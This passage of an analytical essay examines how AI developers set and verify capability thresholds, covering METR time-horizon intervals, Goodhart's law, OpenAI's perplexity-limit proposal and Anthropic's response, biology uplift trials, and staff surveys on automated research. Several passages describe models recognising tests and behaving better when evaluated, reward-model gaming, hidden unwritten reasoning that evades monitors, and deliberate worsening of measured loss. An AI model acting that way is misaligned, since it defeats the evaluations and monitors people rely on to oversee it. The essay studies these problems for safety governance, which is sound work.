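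A developer can prevent that argument by stating in advance which figure counts. It will sometimes add safeguards too early if the top of the interval triggers the response, and too late if the bottom does. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute figures. Mythos Preview and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 attempted much the same tasks, so an error in how METR judged the tasks' length would affect both estimates in the same direction. Even so, Understanding AI gives METR's interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours, which contains the whole interval for Mythos Preview.

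More tasks would narrow these intervals, but they would not help if the model recognises that it is being tested. It may then behave as it expects the evaluator to want, so a clean result could mean that the model is safe or only that it noticed the test. The error can go either way, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains. OpenAI studied models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated, and found that these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were useful for ranking models, but they gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour, which a fixed cut-off depends on.

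### Anthropic's move to an argued case

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance. Its first safety policy, from September 2023, had described particular tests and the scores that would trigger stronger safeguards. The new version stated the capability thresholds in words. To treat a major new model as below them, Anthropic now had to argue in a written report that the model was unlikely to reach them, even with foreseeable improvements in prompting and tools. The argument combined test results with an analysis of how harm might come about and a forecast of progress. Anthropic made the change because the science of testing was changing quickly. A test written into a policy might be out of date, or turn out to measure the wrong thing, by the time a model was ready for testing.

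SaferAI called the update a step backwards. An outsider with a copy of the test can check whether a model meets a pass mark, but checking an argued case takes expertise and evidence, and the company publishes only some of the evidence.

Both sides can find support in the case of Opus 4.6. Binding tests would have forced Anthropic to add stronger safeguards that the model may not have needed, but because it could argue its case instead, Anthropic could rely mainly on its staff survey. A developer could make its decisions partly checkable again by giving its tests and cut-offs to an outside body shortly before each evaluation. The tests would be recent enough to suit the model, and nobody could adjust the cut-offs to fit the result.

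### Goodhart's law

Even a good test may stop working once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

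In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, selecting for the best score also selects for luck. Suppose ten snapshots of a model all misbehave 5% of the time. A developer tests each in 100 scenarios and releases the one with the best result. That snapshot will typically have misbehaved in about 2 of its 100 scenarios, but it will still misbehave 5% of the time in use.

The extremal variant occurs when a measure tracks the real goal over the usual range but stops tracking it when optimised heavily. *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* discusses an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write summaries that would be scored highly by a second model, which had learned to imitate human ratings. The summaries improved at first. With further training the scores kept rising, but people rated the summaries badly because they had become nearly gibberish.

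In the causal variant, someone changes the measure without changing what normally produces it. A low rate of harmful answers on a benchmark usually goes with good safeguards. If a developer trains its model to refuse questions like those in the benchmark, the rate will fall, but the model may be no safer when people ask about other dangers.

Finally, in the adversarial variant, someone with an interest in the measure works to distort it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, considered a limit on the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. Companies would have a reason to relabel such work. Westover and Sheffield therefore looked for a definition that would still slow progress if companies tried this, and they preferred counting harmless work by mistake to missing capability work.

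### Perplexity as a common limit

All four variants bear on a proposal OpenAI made in November 2026. In the essay *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for the limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had set out the technical case earlier that month in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

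Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *p*₁ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, *p*₂ to the one that came second, and so on up to *p*ₙ, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

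Suppose a passage has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to −3.32, so the log-perplexity is 3.32 / 4 = 0.83. The perplexity is about 2.3, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0. Researchers also call log-perplexity the loss. In this debate they measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems and completing tasks.

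On OpenAI's main test set, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7. Pachocki reports that models developed transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once log-perplexity fell below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems one after another. He expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

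That ignorance is the main argument for using perplexity. A benchmark can test only for abilities that someone has thought of, and it stops distinguishing between models once they score near the maximum. Researchers have tracked perplexity since before GPT-2, and developers can measure it before the later training that turns a raw model into a capable agent. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a level of perplexity and other measurements that they will not pass until they reach a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki considers this urgent because AI could produce a burst of improvements in pretraining as early as 2027, and work on alignment and monitoring probably would not keep up.

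### Testing the objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data and published the company's own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But he argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into one scale. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures:

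| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

This objection is well supported. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* also attributes the advances in o1, o3 and GPT-5 to reinforcement learning rather than larger pretraining runs. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so a limit based only on loss would have reflected very little of the progress between them. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond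 the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that AI laws around the world largely assumed that progress came from scaling up pretraining.

However, Pachocki had already conceded this point and proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". The objection is therefore decisive against a limit on loss alone, but OpenAI did not propose one. The objection also weakens Pachocki's claim that new abilities come mainly from lower loss. OpenAI's models below 0.8 also differed from GPT-4 in their later training, so the published curve cannot separate the effect of lower loss from that of later training. Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a guess about where the next danger lies.

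Kaplan's second objection is based on Goodhart's law. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks that a company could make its measured loss worse without making its model weaker, at almost no cost. Kaplan gave no example of a company doing this, and none had a reason to. But perplexity's good record comes from years when researchers were trying to make the number as low as possible. The measure may not hold up under a limit, when some of them would want it to look high.

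Outside measurement would help, but perplexity is unusually hard for outsiders to measure. OpenAI calculates it on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*). Other companies cannot run the same test, and if OpenAI published the code, they could train on it. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, has objected that companies' scores are not directly comparable (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*). Anthropic's loss curve uses its own data and units, so readers can compare its shape with that of OpenAI's curve, but not its height (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026).

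Companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average. If another model gave the four-token passage above the same overall probability but divided it into three tokens, its log-perplexity would be 3.32 / 3 = 1.11 instead of 0.83. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference. The choice of text is harder to correct for, because a model trained mostly on code will predict code well and may predict novels badly. A neutral body could keep a varied collection of secret texts and run every company's raw model on it, if the companies agreed to give it access.

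Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, either, since some of any text is unpredictable. Pachocki expects small gains to matter more as models approach that floor. If the floor were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable error, but if it were 0.30, the same fall would remove only 13%. Equal reductions in loss may therefore bring very different gains in capability, which makes it hard to space a series of limits. PYMNTS also reports that Google DeepMind researchers object that low perplexity does not prove a model is accurate. They are right, but this matters less here because OpenAI proposes perplexity as a measure of capability, and a model can be dangerous without being reliable.

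Kaplan's third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments for such training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also cites Anthropic's automated misalignment tests, in which scores fall as the scale of pretraining rises, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

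The incentive is plausible, but the evidence that the shift would be more dangerous is thinner. It comes from only four models, which differ in more than pretraining. Kaplan acknowledges that models' growing ability to recognise tests complicates the scores, and this could make the strongest models look better than they are. Better pretraining has dangers too. Kaplan accepts that stronger raw models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on monitoring for much the same reason. If both stages of training carry risks, a limit has to cover both.

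OpenAI's proposal is not yet a safety goal that anyone could check. As Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes, it does not specify the first limit, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Even if the limit were specified, someone would have to decide whether a new monitoring method was good enough to let companies continue once they reached it. Altman and Brockman accept that interpreting the standards will take some judgement.

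Kaplan would keep loss as a measure alongside general capability after all training, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan also wants outside auditors stationed inside companies. The commentator Ben Lorica similarly argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. Kaplan's combination of measures would catch a model like o3. But benchmarks saturate, models may recognise a test of whether they evade monitoring, and METR and Anthropic already disagree about how much AI speeds up research. Companies would also need a rule for what to do if only one measure passed its limit.

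Perplexity still compares well with the computing-power thresholds in current law. California's Senate Bill 53 treats a model as a frontier model if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, but Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less. Perplexity reflects gains from better algorithms that such thresholds miss, provided the gains come from pretraining.

Kaplan suggests combining the measures with a waiting period, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed as legislation. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. An auditor could check the dates easily, though someone would still have to decide which models count as much more capable.

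## Controlled trials with human participants

Test scores measure what a model can do by itself, but many capability thresholds concern what people could do with its help. An uplift trial measures that help directly. Researchers randomly assign participants to a group that gets the AI system or a comparison group that gets only ordinary resources, such as a search engine. Both groups attempt the same task, and assessors score the results, ideally without knowing who was in which group. Because assignment is random, the groups should be about equally talented and motivated, so a large difference in their scores is probably due to the AI.

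*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) objects to the word "uplift" because it implies that AI helps. It recommends naming the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison instead, which is good advice for anyone setting a goal. A promise to add safeguards "if a trial shows uplift" specifies none of these. The promise would be much harder to reinterpret later if it applied when novices with a given model complete a set of laboratory tasks at least 15 percentage points more often than novices with a search engine.

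### The precautions of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than it had used for any earlier model. These protections, called AI Safety Level 3, make it harder to misuse a model for catastrophic harm and harder to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started preparing them before any model required them, because it expected one soon would.

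Part of the evidence came from uplift trials on bioweapons. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes Jared Kaplan as saying that novices performed at a "significantly greater" level with Opus 4 than with Google search or earlier models. Biosecurity experts graded the novices' plans, so the trials could not show whether a novice could carry one out. Anthropic concluded more cautiously that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop such weapons.

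OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run programs. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that there was no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the company's High level in biology. OpenAI applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

The test results in the system card were mixed. The model scored above the 80th-percentile score among PhD-level experts (63%) but below the experts' combined answers (80%) on questions about practical know-how that is hard to find in print. It scored below the median expert on questions about repairing faulty laboratory protocols. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, gave it ten questions that required searching the scientific literature and that OpenAI's earlier model o3 usually got wrong. The new model answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts who used the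 model for three to five hours each thought it could considerably help people who already had laboratory experience. They thought inexperienced users would still lack practical skills, and they found errors that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

OpenAI based its decision on the trend. Its previous models had already been close to the High threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model over it. This approach accounts for gradual gains that a developer could miss by comparing each model only with the last one. OpenAI used the same wording for GPT-5 and was still treating new models as High in biology in August 2026.

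### A trial in a real laboratory

Neither company knew whether novices could turn a model's advice into laboratory work. The best evidence so far comes from a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The non-profit Active Site ran the trial between June and August 2025, with funding from the Frontier Model Forum and others. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped design it.

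The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with internet access and the latest models from the three companies, with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to a group with internet access but no AI. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that used harmless materials to imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

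Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so, compared with five in the group without AI. The table shows this result and the results for each task. A ratio above 1 means the AI group did better.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
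| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring small volumes | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, so they could be due to chance. Some secondary results favoured AI more clearly. The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of the others. That difference is significant, but Hong and colleagues made several comparisons without adjusting for their number, so one could have come out significant by chance.

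Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead on 21 of them. These 21 results are weaker evidence than they appear because they are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Under a statistical model that allowed for this, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Another model, which pooled results across all five tasks, gave an estimate that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

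### What a null result can hide

The main result depends on only nine successful people, and a trial with so few successes can easily miss a real effect. The chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size is called its power. For two groups of equal size, with true success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

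The 1.96 comes from the usual standard for significance and the 0.84 from a power of 80%. Suppose 5% of the comparison group succeed and AI doubles this to 10%. Then *n* is 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group. Hong and colleagues tested only for an improvement, which lowers the number needed to about 340 per group, but their groups had only 77 and 76 people.

The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and 75 people per group give 90% power to detect a difference that large. But the tasks were much harder than pilot tests had suggested, and the success rate without AI was only 6.6%. At that rate, they calculated, the power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%, was about 36%. A trial like theirs would therefore miss such an effect nearly two times in three.

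For setting a goal, the interval around the main result is therefore more useful than the summary "no significant difference", because it contains the effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. At the bottom of the interval, AI cuts the success rate to about a quarter of what it is without AI, and at the top it multiplies it by 2.6. Both estimates of the multiplier in the earlier invented example, 1.05 from source A and 2 from source B, lie well inside this interval. The developer in that example could tolerate a multiplier of 1.1. By the formula above, a trial would need about 31,000 people per group to reliably detect an increase of that size, from 5% to 5.5%.

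Whether the trial was reassuring depends on the limit a developer had set. In absolute terms, the 95% interval runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. A developer that had promised to add safeguards at a 15-point gain could fairly say that these models, used by these people for eight weeks, had stayed below it. It could not say so if it had chosen 5 points, because the interval includes gains larger than that.

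In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate forecasting. Their median prediction was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. When 65 of them answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

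Some researchers would abandon significance tests altogether. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a small pilot study at Los Alamos, argues that uplift studies should aim for a rich description of how people use an AI system, because regulators do not currently need a single "go/no-go" answer. Such a description could show a developer which stage of the work most needs a safeguard. But a capability threshold requires a yes-or-no answer, and a developer with only a description would have to use judgement to reach one.

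### Why written tests gave a different answer

In another study published in February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve in writing or on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat the experts on three of the four tests with an expert baseline.

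The tasks are a more likely explanation for the difference than newer models, since participants in both studies could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. A model can supply most of a written answer, but it cannot handle a pipette or keep cells free of contamination. Participants in the laboratory trial, with or without AI, named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models gave usable instructions for cell culture but often produced wrong DNA sequences for the cloning task, and a novice may be unable to recognise such an error.

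The study by Zhang and colleagues also has weaknesses. Ten people did all the work on six of the eight tests, alternating between using AI and not using it instead of being assigned at random, so the result depends heavily on how those ten used the models. The novices' victory over the experts is also less impressive because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. This difference in time does not explain the gap between novices with AI and novices without it, which is too large to dismiss.

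Participants in both studies seem to have used the models poorly. In the written tests, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Trial results depend on the users' skill as well as the model, so novices might later get much more out of the same models with practice or better software.

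The two results leave a developer unsure whether the danger is real, because the written tests do not rule it out and the laboratory trial does not confirm it.

### Software developers who misjudged their own speed

Trials can also inform thresholds for automating AI research, which require developers to know how much AI speeds up programming. METR ran one in early 2025 with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. The programmers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a commentary on the work, notes that the programmers nevertheless thought AI was speeding them up. A survey of them would therefore have got the direction of the effect wrong (the next section covers such surveys).

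METR started a second trial in August 2025, with better tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. This time the results suggested that AI saved time. The ten returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they held back some tasks rather than risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

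Suppose that AI halves the time a developer needs for half of their tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks are equally long, AI saves 25% of the developer's time. But if the developer holds back the tasks that AI speeds up and submits only the others, the trial will find no saving. Because of this bias, METR thinks that its estimates probably understate the gain, and that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. Since the bias mostly lowers the estimate, a trial like this could still show that AI speeds up programming if the measured gain were large enough, but it could not rule out a large speed-up.

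METR is considering other designs. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing favourable ones, but the tasks would be less like their real work. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout would also prevent that choice, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to reach the same statistical power. Biology trials may run into similar trouble as more people come to use AI for everyday questions, because a group that works without it will be harder to recruit and less typical of how people work. In the laboratory trial, only four of the 76 people in the internet-only group admitted to using AI for the study, and none used it often.

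### Old models, novices and harmless tasks

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, writes for METR (2026) that four new frontier models appeared while it was running. Participants could use GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 after their release, but only for the last weeks or days of the trial. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and companies have released several stronger generations of models since. The trial is now better evidence about how hard novices find laboratory work than about how much current AI helps them.

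Righetti proposes running a large trial about every six months and using it to check the quicker tests that developers run on each new model. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to a leading biology benchmark, but it occupied four people for more than a year. Righetti thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. The plan also assumes that a developer can tighten its safeguards if a trial's results are worrying. A developer can do this for a model that runs on its own servers, but not for one whose weights anyone can download.

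Novices may also be the wrong people to study, because experts start much closer to being able to cause harm. Experts might gain more from AI too, since they can tell when a model's answer is wrong and ask a better question. Anthropic's trial with PhD-level experts and Opus 4.6 addressed part of this problem, but it covered only written protocols. Testing whether AI helps expert teams to create something new is harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define and the work can be dangerous.

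The tasks were also only a proxy for building a weapon, and could overstate or understate a real attacker's chance of success. Active Site made success easier by supplying an equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplifying some of the work and not asking anyone to combine the separate tasks. But participants had only four hours a day for eight weeks and could not study at home or ask another person for help, while an attacker might spend a year on the work and have accomplices. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

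### Acting before the trial reports

Anthropic added its protections a month before the laboratory trial began and nine months before the results appeared. If it had waited for the results, Opus 4 and several of its successors would have gone without the protections until then. Waiting would also have gained Anthropic little, because the results were compatible both with no effect and with more than a doubling of novices' success.

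Safeguards also take time to build. Righetti estimates that recent filters for weapons-related requests took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that starts only when a trial finds a danger will be late. Using filters early also gives the company a chance to find weaknesses and to block fewer legitimate scientific questions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, made a similar case in *Risky Business*, which praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence.

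The main objection is that if companies keep announcing precautions against dangers that trials then fail to find, people may ignore their warnings when a trial does find one. Biologists whose questions the filters refuse have particular reason to lose patience.

The simplest form of the charge fails because both companies said at the time that they lacked proof. A trial without a significant result does not contradict someone who said only that they could not rule out the danger. Kaplan's remark about "significantly greater" performance is more open to criticism, because a reader could easily take it to mean that novices had come closer to making a weapon, when experts had only graded plans.

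The objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's use of the word "High". The label is meant for models that give novices meaningful help, yet the company has applied it as a precaution since July 2025. If a trial showed that a model gives such help, the label would not change. OpenAI could fix this by marking each High rating as precautionary or confirmed, and stating what evidence would change a rating from one to the other.

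The harm a response could do matters too. If the danger turns out to be small, a filter that blocks a narrow range of questions does limited damage, and the company can remove it. Halting development for a year on the same evidence would do far more damage and be much harder to defend afterwards (a later section covers who should bear the burden of proof).

A developer can also make a precaution less like a false alarm by announcing in advance what would end it. It might promise to relax its filters if, in a trial of its current models, the whole 95% interval for novices' gain fell below 5 percentage points, and to strengthen them if the whole interval fell above 5 points. The 2025 trial, whose interval reached 6.9 points, would have triggered neither response. A trial with 430 people per group and a 5% success rate in both would give an interval of about 3 points either side of zero, so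 the developer could relax the filters.

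## Staff surveys and expert forecasts

Developers rely on people's judgement when they can measure little directly. Models may already score near the maximum on automated tests, a trial may take longer than the gap between two releases, and some harms have never happened. Asking people takes little effort, and a company can do it before anyone outside has access to a model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes accurate surveys of staff and managers as one of the best current ways to tell how much AI speeds up work inside AI companies. But surveys measure opinion, and people have often overestimated how useful AI is.

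### Sixteen people and a "very low" risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four kinds of catastrophe, one of which would come from AI that automates research. Progress might become so fast that it upsets the balance of power between countries, or AI systems with dangerous goals might gain control of new technology. Anthropic judged this risk "very low" because Claude Opus 4.6 could not do all the work that research requires.

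The case rested mainly on the staff survey described earlier, because the model had done too well on the other tests. On one set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out that the model matched an entry-level researcher, but it scored 0.613. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and thought the pace had been fairly steady for a year, but it had low confidence in that estimate.

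By Anthropic's count, none of the 16 respondents thought Opus 4.6 was likely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users, so Anthropic included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. Some of their experience was with earlier snapshots of the model. Respondents thought it had strong "raw power" but lacked taste, lost track of context in large codebases and was bad at revising a plan when new information arrived. They estimated their own productivity gains at between 30% and 700%.

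METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) finds that the evidence does not adequately support the section's conclusion, and it grades each objection by importance.

One objection METR graded as significant was to the survey's answer options. The lowest probability a respondent could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic would have got the same result whether all 16 respondents put the chance at 45% or at 1%, but only 1% would support calling the risk very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

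It treated the sample size as a minor issue. If the 16 had been a random sample and all had answered no, up to 17% of the staff could still have disagreed, at 95% confidence. Surveying the whole company would remove that uncertainty but would not show whether people who answered "no" put the probability at 45% or 1%.

The wording may also have pushed people towards "no". The survey's title referred to ASL-4, Anthropic's next level of safeguards, and according to its opening line, staff answers were a main input on ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the framing a minor issue too, along with Anthropic's decision to follow up only with the five people whose first answers suggested a higher risk. METR saw summaries of those conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic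 had pressed anyone hard. But Anthropic counted one of the five as a "no" even though that person never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 negative answers and one missing.

METR also doubted that anyone could answer such a question reliably. Programmers in its 2025 trial had misjudged whether AI was speeding them up or slowing them down, even though they were judging work they had just finished. Anthropic's staff had to imagine what a new model could do with tools nobody had built yet.

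Even a reliable answer would not have shown that the risk was low. Suppose AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose what to study. Research would not be fully automated, but progress could still become dangerously fast. METR therefore objected to taking "cannot fully automate research" to mean "low risk". It also wanted Anthropic to justify its assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, though METR thought this was probably right.

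METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a scientific field. The record of public use is good evidence, but a developer can only get it by releasing the model, so it cannot help with the decision to release.

METR published its review in two versions, the second of which took account of corrections it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic would state that one respondent had never directly answered, and would specify that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the software around the model. These corrections would make the description of the survey accurate but would not strengthen the survey itself, and the objections about answer options and calibration remain in both versions. By November the question had become harder. In its *Review of the "Risks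 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August edition, METR again found the risk low but thought that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold.

A developer that has to rely on its staff's judgement could avoid most of these problems by setting the survey rules before the model is ready. It could ask for a percentage, word the question neutrally, follow up with a random selection of respondents regardless of their answers, and publish the spread of answers. It could also commit to treating the threshold as crossed if, for example, more than a tenth of respondents put the chance above 20%. Those numbers would be arbitrary, but the developer could not adjust them after seeing the answers.

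### Why twelvefold productivity is not twelvefold research

Anthropic's employees have reported rapidly growing productivity gains from AI. In an early company survey, they reported a boost of 50%. With Opus 4.6, the median employee reported a doubling of output. In March 2026, according to The Decoder, 130 employees gave a median estimate of four times as much output with Mythos Preview, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. The Indian Express (2026), citing METR's November assessment, reports that by October users of the company's best internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive on average. The same assessment estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before, a measurement covered in the next section.

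The twelvefold figure comes from interviews and informal polls on the company's Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because individual gains are not the same as gains for the whole company.

Some direct evidence suggests that very high answers are exaggerated. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, about AI's effect on their work. Seven of them claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of the seven and was confident that both had overstated their gain. It was suspicious of two more. Only one seemed to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR suspected that even this gain was in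 quantity rather than value.

People may also answer a different question from the one that matters. METR asked separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would take without AI) and value (how much more useful work people produced). The median answer was 3 times for speed, but between 1.4 and 2 times for the three versions of the value question. This gap could arise if AI leads people to take on less important work. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may add little to the project, and the researcher would not have built it without AI.

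AI also does not speed up every part of research. Suppose a project takes 12 weeks, with people working for six and waiting the other six for experiments to run on the company's chips. If AI makes the people 12 times as fast, their work takes half a week, but the project still takes 6.5 weeks. Everyone on it could truthfully report a twelvefold gain, even though the research went only 1.85 times as fast.

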